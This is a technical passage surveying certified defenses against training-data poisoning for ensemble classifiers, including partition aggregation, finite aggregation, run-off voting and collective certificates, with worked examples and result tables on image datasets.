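The closest competitor is DPA, which Wang and colleagues report as well ahead on CIFAR-10 against 10 and 20 poisoned examples. But as the first section explained, DPA no longer has a clear lead if the attacker alters 10 images. Against 20 altered images, DPA with 250 partitions certifies 18.99%, and random subsampling certifies below 25%.

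The comparison has other problems. The two DPA figures that Wang and colleagues quote come from different ensembles, one with 50 partitions and one with 250, and neither ensemble reached both. The networks also differ. Even for an attacker who only inserts examples, the figures for bagging are probably too low, because Jia and colleagues computed most of their results against all attacks, and certifying against insertions alone requires a smaller lead. With m = 500, surviving 10 altered images requires a lead of 19 percentage points, while surviving 10 inserted ones requires only 10.5.

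Some of DPA's advantage is still real, and probably much of it comes from not having to estimate vote shares. With 1,000 models and a split vote, the confidence bounds add roughly 15 points to the lead that a prediction needs. Surviving 10 altered images would therefore take a lead of about 34 points, instead of the 19 that would be enough without the bounds. DPA with partitions of 500 images needs a lead of 20 points to survive 10 insertions or removals, with no extra margin for estimation. Training more models narrows the bounds, and Jia and colleagues found that certified accuracy rose as they increased the number of models from 1,000 to 5,000 and 10,000, but each tenfold increase cuts the estimation error by only about two thirds.

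### Other ways of drawing the subsamples

The subsamples don't have to be drawn with replacement. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) gives a general certificate for voting over random selections, with a simpler proof that doesn't use the Neyman-Pearson lemma. It covers drawing with replacement, drawing without replacement and binomial selection, in which each example enters the subsample independently with a fixed probability. In each case, the certificate depends on the chance that a subsample contains no poison. For the worked example, the three schemes give radii of 331, 330 and 331. The paper claims a tighter bound than that of Jia and colleagues, but for drawing with replacement the two bounds differ only in their rounding terms.

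A larger gain is possible if the attacker can make only small changes to each example. Plain bagging treats a slightly altered image as if the attacker had replaced it entirely. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* adds random noise to the examples in each subsample, which makes a clean image hard to distinguish from its slightly altered version. The method groups the subsamples by how many poisoned examples they contain, bounds the f-divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the clean and poisoned versions of each group, and averages the bounds, weighted by each group's probability. Without noise, the resulting certificate is the same as the original bagging certificate. With noise, it can also cover changes to the test input, such as a backdoor trigger. Unlike the original bagging certificate, it covers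 only changes to existing training examples, not insertions.

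## Finite aggregation: letting the parts overlap

The DPA certificate subtracts two votes from the winner's lead for every poisoned example. Poisoning many of the partitions would reduce the lead by less, because their models already vote for the rival or for a third class. With disjoint partitions, this doesn't help the defender. A winner with a lead of 20 votes has at least 20 models voting for it, and an attacker with ten poisoned examples needs to target only ten of them. Wang and colleagues addressed this with finite aggregation, presented at ICML 2022, which lets the training sets overlap so that each example reaches several models. If those models disagree, one poisoned example reduces the winner's lead, as a share of all votes, by less than DPA has to assume.

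### Splitting and spreading

The defender chooses k as in DPA, and also a spreading degree d, which is the number of models that see each example. The method then has four steps:

1. Split the training set into kd small partitions, or buckets, with the same kind of hash as in DPA.
2. Spread the buckets over kd training sets. Each bucket goes to d of them, and each training set receives d buckets.
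3. Train one base model on each training set, with the same precautions as in DPA to make training repeatable.
4. Let all kd models vote, as in DPA.

Each bucket holds about 1/(kd) of the data, so a training set of d buckets holds about 1/k, the same as a partition in DPA. Each example is used to train d of the kd models, which is also a share of 1/k. With d = 1, the method is the same as DPA.

A random number generator with a fixed seed picks the spreading rule's d offsets once. Bucket j goes to the training sets numbered j plus each offset, wrapping around to zero after the last set. For example, k = 3 and d = 3 give nine buckets and nine training sets. If the offsets are 0, 2 and 3, bucket 4 goes to sets 4, 6 and 7, and set 4 consists of buckets 1, 2 and 4. The rule doesn't depend on the data, so inserting an example can't change where any other example goes.

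Random offsets keep the overlap between any two models' training sets small. With k = 50 and d = 32, two training sets share on average 0.6 of their 32 buckets. If the offsets were 0 to 31, neighbouring sets would share 31 buckets and their models would probably vote alike, but the method depends on models disagreeing.

### A worked example with a cat

Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a picture of a cat. Under DPA with six models, three vote for cat and one each for dog, deer and bird. One poisoned example in a partition whose model votes for cat can change that vote to dog, leaving cat and dog tied at two. If the attacker changes it to bird instead, bird wins the tie because it comes before cat in CIFAR-10's class list, so the certified radius is zero.

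Finite aggregation with k = 6 and d = 2 has twelve models. Suppose they vote in the same proportions, with six for cat and two each for dog, deer and bird. Each bucket goes to two neighbouring models, and the votes happen to fall in this order, with the last model next to the first:

cat, dog, cat, deer, cat, bird, cat, dog, cat, deer, cat, bird

Cat leads dog by six votes to two. The table shows the effect of one poisoned example if it changes the votes of both models it reaches to dog.

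| Votes of the two models that share the bucket | Number of buckets | Result after the attack | Fall in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 4 | cat 5, dog 3 | 2 |
| cat and deer | 4 | cat 5, dog 4 | 3 |
| cat and bird | 4 | cat 5, dog 4 | 3 |

One poisoned example can at most narrow cat's lead over dog to five votes to four. This cuts the lead by 3 of 12 votes (25%), compared with 2 of 6 (33.3%) under DPA. Cat also keeps its lead if the attacker picks deer or bird instead of dog, so the certified radius is one. Two poisoned examples are enough to change the result, since they can switch two cat models, a deer model and a bird model to dog, which then wins by six votes to four.

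The order of the votes favours the defender. If two neighbouring models had both voted for cat, a poisoned example in the bucket they share could have changed both votes and tied cat with dog at four votes each.

### The theorem

The letters *w*, *v* and *t* stand for the winner's votes, a rival's votes and the tie-break, as in the DPA theorem, but the votes are now out of kd. For each bucket j, let *w*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ be the votes for the same two classes among the d models that train on that bucket. An attacker who poisons bucket j can at worst turn all d models into votes for the rival. The lead then falls by two for each model that voted for the winner, by one for each that voted for a third class, and by nothing for each that already voted for the rival. These add up to

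*e*ⱼ = d + *w*ⱼ − *v*ⱼ.

Theorem 2 of Wang and colleagues guarantees that the prediction withstands r insertions and removals if, for every rival,

(sum of the r largest values of *e*ⱼ) ≤ *w* − *v* − *t*.

The proof is short. An attack of size r touches at most r buckets, and only the models that train on those buckets can change. Even if the attacker picks the r most damaging buckets, the winning class keeps a lead of at least *t*, so the prediction stays the same. Checking a prediction only requires sorting kd numbers for each rival class.

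Each *e*ⱼ is at most 2d. If they all equalled 2d, the condition would be the DPA rule applied to the same vote shares, so the theorem never gives a smaller radius than that rule. It also never gives a radius above k/2, because in a unanimous vote every *e*ⱼ equals 2d.

The theorem can underestimate the radius when two buckets share a model. In the cat example, poisoning two neighbouring buckets can affect three models that voted cat, deer and cat. The lead really falls by five votes, but the theorem adds three and three to get six because it counts the shared model twice. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) studies ensembles that predict a number by taking the median of their models' answers. It proves that finding the exact radius is NP-hard when training sets overlap, so an efficient method for all cases probably doesn't exist.

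### How much overlap can help

A short calculation limits the possible gain. Each model trains on d buckets, so adding up *e*ⱼ over all buckets counts every vote d times. If *g* is the winner's lead as a share of all votes, the average *e*ⱼ is d(1 + *g*). The r largest values add up to at least r times the average, and the whole lead is *g*kd votes, so the radius can be at most

k*g* / (1 + *g*),

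while DPA gives about k*g*/2. With k = 50 and ignoring ties, a lead of 20% gives a radius of 5 under DPA and at most 8 with overlap. For a lead of 50% the figures are 12 and 16, and for a lead of 90% they are 22 and 23. Overlap can therefore help a lot in close votes and hardly at all in lopsided ones.

Reaching the limit would require every bucket to reduce the lead equally, but the attacker can pick the worst buckets. Suppose that k = 50 and d = 32, and that 60% of the 1,600 models vote for the winner, 10% for the runner-up and the rest for other classes. If these votes are scattered at random, an average bucket can reduce the lead by 48 votes, and the 13 worst buckets can reduce it by about 58 each. Under DPA's rule, every bucket counts as 64 votes. The radius is 13, one more than under DPA and three short of the limit.

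Small values of d help little, because the attacker can easily find a bucket whose models all vote for the winner. With k = 250, d = 3 and 60% of the votes for the winner, about 160 of the 750 buckets are like this, which is more than an attacker would need for any attack the ensemble could withstand. With d = 16, only about one bucket in 4,000 is like this.

### Infinite aggregation

As d grows, the buckets shrink until each holds at most one example, and every example is used to train its own random selection of 1/k of the models. This limit, which Wang and colleagues call infinite aggregation, is the same classifier as binomial selection in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* when each example enters a subsample with probability 1/k. Wang and colleagues' conference slides show DPA at one end of the scale, with d = 1, and bagging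 and its relatives at the other, with d infinite.

The certificate still compares the lead with the sum of the r largest effects, now divided by k. Removing an existing example has an effect of 1 plus the winner's lead among the models trained on that example. In finite aggregation an attacker can aim an inserted example at the worst bucket. Here the attacker can't aim it at a subsample that hasn't been drawn yet, so inserting an example always has the average effect, 1 + *g*.

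Wang and colleagues argue that this certificate estimates the attacker's power more closely than those for bagging, which use only the label probabilities, but it can still be smaller. In the earlier example with 60,000 images, subsamples of about 100, and label probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, k is 600 and *g* is 0.85, so the infinite aggregation certificate can't exceed 275. Binomial selection with its original certificate gives 331 altered images, which also covers any 331 insertions and removals. The new certificate is smaller here because it adds up the effects of poisoned examples as if no two of them ever reached the same model, whereas the older one counts each poisoned subsample once.

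Wang and colleagues present the theorem as a link between the two families of defenses, not as a new defense. A defender could only estimate its terms, as with the label probabilities in bagging. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the closer estimate may partly explain why DPA outperforms random subsampling in experiments, but the example above makes that doubtful.

### Results

Wang and colleagues used the same datasets, network and training settings as Levine and Feizi. For the largest d they tried in each setting, the table shows the attack size at which certified accuracy rose most. The last two columns compare the two certificates on the same set of models. They give the share of test inputs whose certified radius grew and the average growth among those inputs.

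| Dataset | k | d | Attack size | DPA | Finite aggregation | Inputs with a larger radius | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 32 | 300 | 77.12% | 80.17% | 58.01% | 17.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 32 | 10 | 46.44% | 50.31% | 37.92% | 1.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 16 | 20 | 34.01% | 37.56% | 50.40% | 3.21 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 32 | 24 | 14.27% | 17.61% | 29.66% | 1.20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 32 | 15 | 30.19% | 34.96% | 46.71% | 2.41 |

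The largest gains are 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB (road signs). Clean accuracy stayed within half a point of DPA's in every setting, as expected, since each model trains on as much data as in DPA.

The gain depends on the size of the attack in roughly the way the limit predicts. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, it was 2.25 points against 3 insertions or removals, 3.87 against 10 and 0.57 against 20, where only lopsided votes can still be certified. The road signs with k = 50 are an exception, because the gain was largest at an attack size of 24, close to the ceiling of 25. Wang and colleagues attribute this to ties. The one vote that a defender sets aside for a possible tie is 2% of the total with 50 models but a negligible share with 1,600.

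At small d the gains mostly disappear. With k = 250 and d = 3 on CIFAR-10, the change in certified accuracy ranged from −0.30 to +0.21 points, and only 0.33% of inputs got a larger radius. Changes this small are close to the noise between training runs. In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) trained the 50-partition DPA ensemble for CIFAR-10 sixteen times and a finite aggregation ensemble with d = 16 four times. Certified accuracy typically varied by about 0.2 points between runs. Finite aggregation's advantage was about two points at an attack size of 10, well beyond the noise, but only 0.18 points at a size of 18.

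Finite aggregation sometimes does worse than DPA. On GTSRB with k = 50 and d = 16, Rezaei and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 35.54% for finite aggregation against 22 insertions or removals, compared with 37.73% for DPA. On MNIST against 500 insertions or removals, finite aggregation with d = 32 reaches 31.09%, compared with 32.42% for DPA. The theorem can't be the cause, because it is never stricter than DPA's rule on the same vote shares. The votes must have been worse, and in both cases the average base model was slightly less accurate than in DPA (73.09% compared with 74.47% on GTSRB).

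The same pattern appears when the overlapping parts are groups of pixels. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) compares 25 models that each see a separate group of CIFAR-10's pixels with 1,000 models whose groups overlap. Overlap raised certified accuracy from 42.5% to 45.8% against 8 altered pixels, but lowered it from 14.2% to 12.7% against 12, the largest radius 25 models can certify. The paper suggests that the bound for overlapping parts gets looser as the radius grows, which can explain a shrinking gain but not a loss.

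Luck in small votes is a more likely cause. Suppose 97% of models would choose the right class for some input and the other 3% would all choose the same wrong one. Twenty-five models then have a 47% chance of a unanimous vote, which earns a radius of 12. A thousand models would split close to 970 to 30, which is not quite enough for that radius.

### The price of d times as many models

Training takes d times as much compute as in DPA, because there are d times as many models and each trains on the same amount of data. Rezaei and colleagues report that training the CIFAR-10 models with k = 250 on one graphics processor took about 3 hours for DPA and about 47.3 hours for finite aggregation with d = 16. Prediction also takes d times as much compute, because every input has to go through all the models. The MNIST ensemble with d = 32 has 38,400 networks.

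Wang and Feizi used narrower networks to reduce the computation DPA needs, but narrower networks can't offset much of the extra computation in finite aggregation. With 1,600 models, their square-root rule would divide the width of each layer by 40, reducing a layer of width 128 to about three channels. Each network would still have to learn from as much data as a DPA model does, and Wang and Feizi tested the rule only on DPA with up to 16 models.

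A defender who mainly fears larger attacks should increase k before increasing d. Against 20 insertions or removals on CIFAR-10, DPA with 250 partitions certifies 34.01% of test images, while finite aggregation with k = 50 and d = 32 certifies 19.93% and trains 1,600 models. Against 10, finite aggregation does better, certifying 50.31% to DPA's 44.31%.

The extra computation could also be used to improve each partition's vote. An anonymous referee suggested training d models on each DPA partition, with different random seeds, and averaging their class scores to determine the partition's single vote. Rezaei and colleagues call this boosted DPA. The DPA certificate still applies, because each example affects only one vote. The table compares boosted DPA with finite aggregation at d = 16, where both train the same number of models on the same amount of data.

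| Dataset | k | Attack size | DPA | Finite aggregation | Boosted DPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 100 | 92.11% | 92.75% | 92.55% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 500 | 32.42% | 31.97% | 41.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 20 | 34.01% | 37.56% | 36.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 60 | 9.25% | 11.09% | 11.82% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 10 | 74.15% | 74.66% | 77.22% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 22 | 37.73% | 35.54% | 48.61% |

Finite aggregation is about a point ahead of boosted DPA on CIFAR-10 with 250 partitions and moderate attacks. Boosted DPA is ahead against large attacks, sometimes by a wide margin, and on the road signs with 50 partitions it is ahead at every attack size that Rezaei and colleagues list. They report even larger gains for boosted DPA on CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, but those figures look inconsistent with their other results. Going from 16 to 32 models per partition raised certified accuracy at an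 attack size of 20 from 25.97% to 46.95%, while doubling d in every other setting they tried changed it by less than one point.

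## Run-off election: a second round between two classes

Finite aggregation and boosted DPA both train more models. Run-off election, which Rezaei and colleagues presented at ICML 2023, instead gets more information out of the models a defender already has. A plurality vote counts only each model's top class, so a vote for the class in third place adds nothing to the winner's lead or the certified radius, even if the model that cast it scores one of the two leaders clearly above the other. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, call such models "wasted" and use the same election for models that are each trained on different features of the data.

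Most classifiers give every class a score and predict the class with the highest one. Run-off election uses these scores twice:

1. Each model votes for its highest-scoring class. The two classes with the most votes go through to the second round.
2. Each model votes for whichever of those two classes it scores higher. The class with more votes wins.

Ties in either round go to the class listed first. A model whose first choice reaches the second round votes for it again, so only the other models' votes change. Those models already computed their class scores in the first round, so the second round needs no further training and almost no extra computation.

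Each model gets one vote per round, and in the second round that vote goes to whichever of the two classes the model scores higher. If the defender added up the scores instead, a single poisoned model could outweigh all the others by giving the attacker's class an enormous score.

### The attacker's two routes

As in DPA, one poisoned example reaches one partition and therefore one model. The attacker may control all of that model's scores, and so its vote in both rounds. To change the prediction, the attacker has to keep the winning class out of the second round or make it lose there.

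Knocking the winner out takes two rivals that both finish ahead of it. Let *A* and *B* be the winner's first-round leads over these two rivals, each reduced by one if the rival would win a tie. Both have to fall below zero. If a poisoned model switches its vote from the winner to the first rival, *A* falls by two and *B* falls by one, because the winner has also lost a vote relative to the second rival. Each poisoned model therefore lowers *A* + *B* by at most three and either lead by at most two. The number of poisoned models needed is the largest of

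(*A* + *B* + 2)/3, (*A* + 1)/2 and (*B* + 1)/2,

rounded up. Hammoudeh and Lowd instead calculate how many models an attacker can poison while the winner still reaches the second round, using a recursion that tries both possible switches at every step. In DPA the two closest rivals are always the cheapest pair to promote.

An opponent must reach the second round and then beat the winner there. If it is already the other finalist, it only has to overturn the winner's second-round lead. Overturning a lead of *h* takes ⌊*h*/2⌋ + 1 poisoned models, with *h* again reduced by one if the opponent wins ties. Any other class must also overtake the other finalist in the first round, and the same formula gives the number of poisoned models needed for that step. One poisoned model can help with both steps, since it can take a first-round vote from the other finalist and a second-round vote from the winner.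 The proof therefore uses the larger of the two numbers, not their sum, and then takes the minimum over all opponents.

An attacker can use whichever route takes fewer changes to the training set, so the smaller of the two numbers is the size of the smallest attack that might succeed. The certified radius is one less than that number. Ooi's Imperial College London thesis, *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, makes this subtraction explicit. The radius counts insertions and removals, as it does for DPA.

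### Twenty models and three classes

Suppose twenty models classify a photograph as deer, dog or horse, with the classes listed in that order. In the first round, nine vote for deer, eight for horse and three for dog. Under a plurality vote the certified radius is zero, because horse would win nine votes to eight if one model switched from deer to horse.

Under run-off election, deer and horse advance to the second round. If all three models that voted for dog score deer above horse, deer wins by twelve votes to eight. The table lists what each attack would require.

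| What the attacker has to achieve | Poisoned models needed |
|---|---|
| Horse beats deer in the second round | 3 |
| Dog replaces horse in the second round and beats deer | 5 |
| Horse and dog both finish ahead of deer in the first round | 4 |

- For horse to win, two switched models would only produce a tie at ten votes each, which goes to deer. A third makes it eleven to nine.
- Dog needs three switches to overtake horse. Suppose five of the eight horse models prefer deer to dog. Deer would then lead dog by fourteen votes to six in a second round, and overturning that takes five switches. The larger number is five.
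- To knock out deer, the attacker has to overcome a lead of one over horse and a lead of six over dog. The formula gives 3, 1 and 3.5, and rounding up the largest gives four. After only three switches from deer to dog, the two would tie at six votes and deer would go through.

The smallest number is three, so the certified radius is two.

When the third class is close behind the top two, the first round limits the certified radius. If the votes are eight for deer, seven for horse and five for dog, moving two votes from deer to dog leaves deer with six and the others with seven each. Deer is then eliminated, however many dog models would have preferred it to horse. The certified radius is therefore at most one, compared with zero for plurality. Hammoudeh and Lowd illustrate the same improvement, from zero to one, with only four models and three classes.

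### When plurality gives the larger radius

Run-off election can also shrink the radius. Suppose ten models vote for deer, five for dog and five for horse. Deer leads by five votes, so its radius under plurality is two. In a run-off, dog reaches the second round on the tie-break. If all five horse models prefer dog to deer, the second round ties at ten votes each. Deer wins because it comes first in the list, but a single poisoned model would reverse the result, so the radius is zero.

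Run-off election can certify a smaller radius than plurality voting only because of the second round, when most of the models that voted for neither finalist prefer the winner's opponent. The first round can't be the cause, because two rivals must pass the winner to eliminate it, while one is enough to beat it in a plurality vote. Ooi describes run-off election as widening the gap between the top two classes, but this happens only when those models mostly prefer the winner.

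Suppose 250 models cast 100 votes for the winner, 60 for the runner-up, 30 for a third class and 60 in total for several smaller classes, with ties going to the winner. The plurality radius is 20. In the second round, the 90 models that voted for neither finalist must each vote for one of them.

| How the 90 remaining models vote | Second-round result | Radius with run-off |
|---|---|---|
| 60 for the winner, 30 for the runner-up | 160 to 90 | 35 |
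| 45 for each | 145 to 105 | 20 |
| 30 for the winner, 60 for the runner-up | 130 to 120 | 5 |

The figures assume that the third class would do no better against the winner than the runner-up does.

When the first-round winner is the right class, the remaining models will probably favour it too, because a model that is better than guessing will usually score the right class above any given wrong one. The main risk comes from similar-looking classes. If the wrong votes are split between dog and horse, the split helps the right class in a plurality vote, but a run-off can combine those votes for one wrong class.

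The second round can also change the prediction. In the vote of nine, eight and three, if the three models that voted for dog had preferred horse, horse would have won by eleven votes to nine. The change may correct an error or introduce one, so run-off election can affect clean accuracy as well as the radii.

A defender can't calculate the certified radius under both plurality voting and run-off election for each input and report the larger. Each certificate covers only one voting rule, and the attacker's poison could affect which rule looks better, so the defender has to choose the rule in advance. With only two classes, as in an ordinary spam filter, run-off election makes no difference because both classes always reach the second round and every model votes as before.

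The run-off does not raise the k/2 ceiling on the certified radius. When the vote is unanimous, the second round has no votes to reassign, so the radius is the same as under plurality voting.

### Combining the run-off with other ensembles

Rezaei and colleagues applied the run-off to plain DPA, finite aggregation and boosted DPA. The run-off adds no training compute, so finite aggregation and boosted DPA still need d times as much as plain DPA.

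Finite aggregation needs a different calculation because one poisoned example reaches d models. For the first-round contest between two classes, the defender can use the theorem from the previous section and add up the largest effects of individual buckets. The second round is simpler because every model votes for one of the two finalists. An attacker can therefore cut the winner's lead by two votes for each affected model that preferred the winner, and by none for the others. Poisoning a bucket can cut the lead by 2d if all d of its models preferred the winner, and by d if half did.

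To bound an attack that knocks the winner out of the run-off, a defender can apply the same method to the sum of the winner's leads over two rivals. Changing a model's vote can lower this sum by three if the model voted for the winner, by one if it voted for a class other than these three, and not at all if it voted for either rival. The attack must also overcome each lead separately, so the bound for that pair of rivals is the largest of the three resulting numbers. The two closest rivals are no longer necessarily the easiest pair for the attacker, because that depends on which models share a bucket. Checking every pair takes 36 calculations with ten classes and 861 with the 43 classes of road signs.

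Boosted DPA keeps the simpler arithmetic of DPA because each partition still has one vote per round, based on the average scores of its d models. Averaging within a partition does not weaken the certificate, which already assumes that an attacker who poisons a partition controls its vote. Averaging across partitions would be dangerous, for the reason given earlier. Boosted DPA is unrelated to boosting, the older technique of training models in sequence to correct each other's errors.

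The averaging removes some of the effect of randomness in training. A small network may choose the wrong class because of its starting weights or the order of its batches, while another network trained on the same images may not. Boosted DPA can't correct errors caused by too little data in the partition, because all d models train on the same examples.

### Where the reported gains come from

Rezaei and colleagues claim in their abstract that run-off election improves certified accuracy by up to 3 to 4 percentage points when used with DPA or finite aggregation. With boosted DPA, they claim a gain of around 12 to 27 points over finite aggregation, the state of the art at the time. Both ranges are for the best settings across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

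The first gain is about as large as finite aggregation's best gains over DPA (3 to 5 points) and well above the variation between training runs (about 0.2 points). For plain DPA, it requires no extra training. According to the abstract, the approach also often beats the state of the art with 32 times less computing power, which fits a comparison between DPA with k models and finite aggregation with d = 32.

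The second gain combines two changes, boosting and the run-off. The previous section compared boosted DPA with finite aggregation without a run-off, and that comparison suggests that most of the gain comes from boosting. The top of the range, 27 points, corresponds to CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, 32 models per partition and an attack size of 20, where boosting accounts for the entire gain. However, the boosted DPA figures for this setting look inconsistent with the others. If the result with 16 models per partition is closer to the truth, the gain over finite aggregation is about 6 points.

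The other end of the range is easier to believe. On MNIST, against 500 insertions or removals, boosting gains 9.35 points over finite aggregation, and a further 3 from the run-off would bring the total to about 12. On the road signs with 50 partitions, boosting alone gains 13 points at an attack size of 22, close to the maximum of 25. Certifying a prediction at that size requires almost every vote, so a few partitions that fail through bad luck in training can prevent certification.

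A defender should usually add the run-off to any of the three ensembles, since it is nearly free.

### Other changes to the vote

Several defenses from 2026 keep the one-round vote and change other parts of the method. Gosch and colleagues take a majority vote over partitions of a graph. *CARVY-FL*, a defense for federated learning (training across many participants' devices), uses a plurality vote and focuses on how to group the participants. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* takes a majority vote but gets larger certified radii by calculating how many flipped labels each base model can withstand. For generated text, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* tests an ensemble that takes a majority vote on each token.

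In *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, each group of examples produces one program, and the program's vote is its list of outputs on a set of inputs shared by all the programs. Two programs with different code cast the same vote if they give the same outputs on all of those inputs. One corrupted example can change only one program's list. A run-off would need a way to choose between two lists for a program whose own list matches neither, and a single program provides no scores for the alternatives.

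Ooi keeps the existing voting rules and calculates their certificates more exactly. The thesis expresses the attack as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a solver finds the most damaging way to distribute the poison among the models. The method works for both finite aggregation and run-off election. For finite aggregation it can give a larger radius even for a single prediction, because it counts a model trained on two poisoned buckets only once.

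## Certifying a whole test set against one attack

The certified accuracies so far are computed as if the attacker could choose new poison for each test input, but a real attacker poisons the training set only once. A collective certificate instead guarantees that at least a certain number of predictions in a set survive a single attack.

Wang and colleagues give the simplest case, a test set of two inputs and an attacker who can flip either correct prediction but not both. Pointwise certified accuracy is 0%, but accuracy can't fall below 50%. This can happen with four spam filters trained on separate partitions if ties go to "wanted". Suppose models 1 and 2 call the first email wanted and models 3 and 4 call it spam, while the votes on the second email are the other way round. Both emails are classified as wanted on the tie-break. A poisoned example can flip the first prediction if it reaches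 model 1 or 2, and the second if it reaches model 3 or 4, but it can't flip both because it reaches only one model.

With an odd number of models and two classes, two inputs are not enough to produce a gap. If one poisoned example can flip either prediction, each prediction wins by a single vote. Any two majorities share at least one model, and poisoning that model can flip both predictions.

### The attack as an integer program

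At ICML 2022, Chen and colleagues presented a collective certificate for any form of bagging, including DPA. They treat the attack as an optimization problem whose variables can only be 0 or 1:

- Each training example has a variable, equal to 1 if the attacker poisons it. These variables may add up to at most r, the attack size.
- The attacker controls every model whose training set contains a poisoned example. On each test input, the winner loses the controlled models that voted for it, and a rival gains all the controlled models that had not already voted for that rival.
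- A prediction counts as changed if some rival overtakes the winner, or draws level and wins the tie.

The solver finds the largest number of predictions that one attack can change, which certifies that at least the remaining number will stay the same. To bound accuracy, the defender counts only the inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly. The bound is tight, meaning that no one can prove a stronger one from the votes and the contents of the training sets alone. Pointwise certification is the special case of a test set with one input. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* adapts the program to conversations in which an attacker must keep a harmful answer in place over several turns.

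### Three models and three inputs

Chen and colleagues illustrate the gap with three models and three inputs, where the attacker can control any one model. Suppose all three inputs are pictures of cats and each model mistakes a different one for a dog.

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | dog | cat | cat | cat |
| x₂ | cat | dog | cat | cat |
| x₃ | cat | cat | dog | cat |

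If the models train on separate partitions, the program needs only one variable per model. Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ be 1 for the models the attacker poisons, and let *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ be 1 for the predictions that change. Cat leads by one vote on x₁, so the attacker has to poison model 2 or model 3 to change that prediction. Poisoning model 1 does nothing there, because it already votes for dog. The same reasoning for the other inputs gives this program:

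maximize *y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃, subject to

- *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ ≤ 1
- *y*₁ ≤ *a*₂ + *a*₃
- *y*₂ ≤ *a*₁ + *a*₃
- *y*₃ ≤ *a*₁ + *a*₂

Adding the last three lines gives *y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃ ≤ 2(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃), which is at most 2. Poisoning model 1 reaches this maximum because it changes the predictions on x₂ and x₃. At least one of the three predictions therefore survives any attack of size one, but the pointwise certificate covers none of them, because each prediction can be changed by some such attack.

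The guarantee doesn't identify which of the three predictions will survive, since the attacker can spare any of them by choosing which model to poison. It is useful to an operator who cares about overall accuracy, but it doesn't protect the recipient of one particular email from an attacker who targets only that email.

### Splitting the test set into groups

Integer programs of this kind are NP-hard, so the time to solve them can grow exponentially with their size. Chen and colleagues split the test set into groups, find the worst attack on each group separately, and add up the losses. The sum is an upper bound on the loss from any single attack, because no attack can damage a group more than the worst attack on that group. For a fixed group size, the total work grows linearly with the number of test inputs.

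Splitting the test set into groups weakens the guarantee, because the attacker may again choose new poison for each group. Groups of one input give the pointwise certificate. In the example above, grouping x₁ with x₂ and leaving x₃ alone does not improve on that. Poisoning model 3 changes the predictions for x₁ and x₂, and poisoning model 1 changes the prediction for x₃, so the losses add up to three.

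### What ordinary bagging can tolerate

The program also gives the limit described in the section on bagging for an attacker who knows the random draws. Once the poisoned examples reach more than half of the models, the collective guarantee is zero. Finding the smallest set of examples that does this is NP-hard.

Because bagging samples at random, a few images can together reach most of the models. With 50 subsamples of 1,200 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing, the average image is in about one subsample. But about 27 images should be in six or more, and five of those whose subsamples overlap little would reach more than 25 of the 50 models. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with these settings, ordinary bagging had a certified accuracy of zero against five poisoned images.

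The obvious remedy is to limit how many models an example can reach. If the limit is Γ and the ensemble has G models, the attacker needs more than G/(2Γ) poisoned examples to control a majority. (The paper prints N, the size of the training set, in place of G, apparently by mistake.)

### Hash bagging

Hash bagging enforces this limit. The defender chooses the number of models G and the subsample size m, and sets k to N/m, rounded down. A hash function splits the training set into k partitions, as in DPA, and one model trains on each. If G is larger than k, a second hash function splits the whole training set again differently, and this repeats with new hash functions until there are G training sets. With six examples, m = 3 and G = 3, the first hash function divides the examples between models 1 and 2, and the second picks about half of them for model 3.

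An inserted or removed example reaches at most one model per hash function, and an altered one reaches at most two. The program therefore needs one variable per model instead of one per training example, which for 50 models on Fashion-MNIST means 50 variables instead of 60,000. The defender can also leave out of the program every prediction whose lead is too large for the attack to overturn. As in DPA, the defender must fix k in advance and not recompute it when the dataset's size changes.

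When G equals k, hash bagging is the same as DPA. When G is larger, it lets the defender choose the number of models and their training-set size independently, but it doesn't appear to give larger certificates. Chen and colleagues found that the collective guarantee on Fashion-MNIST peaked when G times m equalled N, which is the DPA setting, and fell slightly as they added more models.

A comparison with finite aggregation suggests why. Its spreading rule fixes which models share a bucket, so some of the models an attacker poisons may already vote for the rival class. Hash bagging uses separate hash functions, so an attacker who can craft a new example with any hash values can choose a different target under each function. Doubling the number of models then doubles both the vote lead and the damage each example can do. On Bank, a two-class dataset from a telemarketing campaign, going from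 20 models to 40 with the same m raised collective certified accuracy against two insertions or removals from 74.64% to 77.18%, but lowered it against three from 58.06% to 52.36%. On Electricity, a two-class dataset of price movements, accuracy barely changed.

### Measured gains and solver time

For Bank and Electricity, Gurobi, a commercial solver, found the exact collective guarantee within 100 seconds. The problem was too hard to solve exactly for the ten-class image datasets, so Chen and colleagues gave the solver two seconds for each prediction that the attack might change, or about 2.6 hours in total for CIFAR-10 with 50 models and an attack of size 10. When time runs out, the solver returns the best bound it has proved, which is valid but may be loose.

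The table gives certified accuracy on the image datasets. Here G equals k, so the ensembles are DPA ensembles. The attack sizes count insertions and removals.

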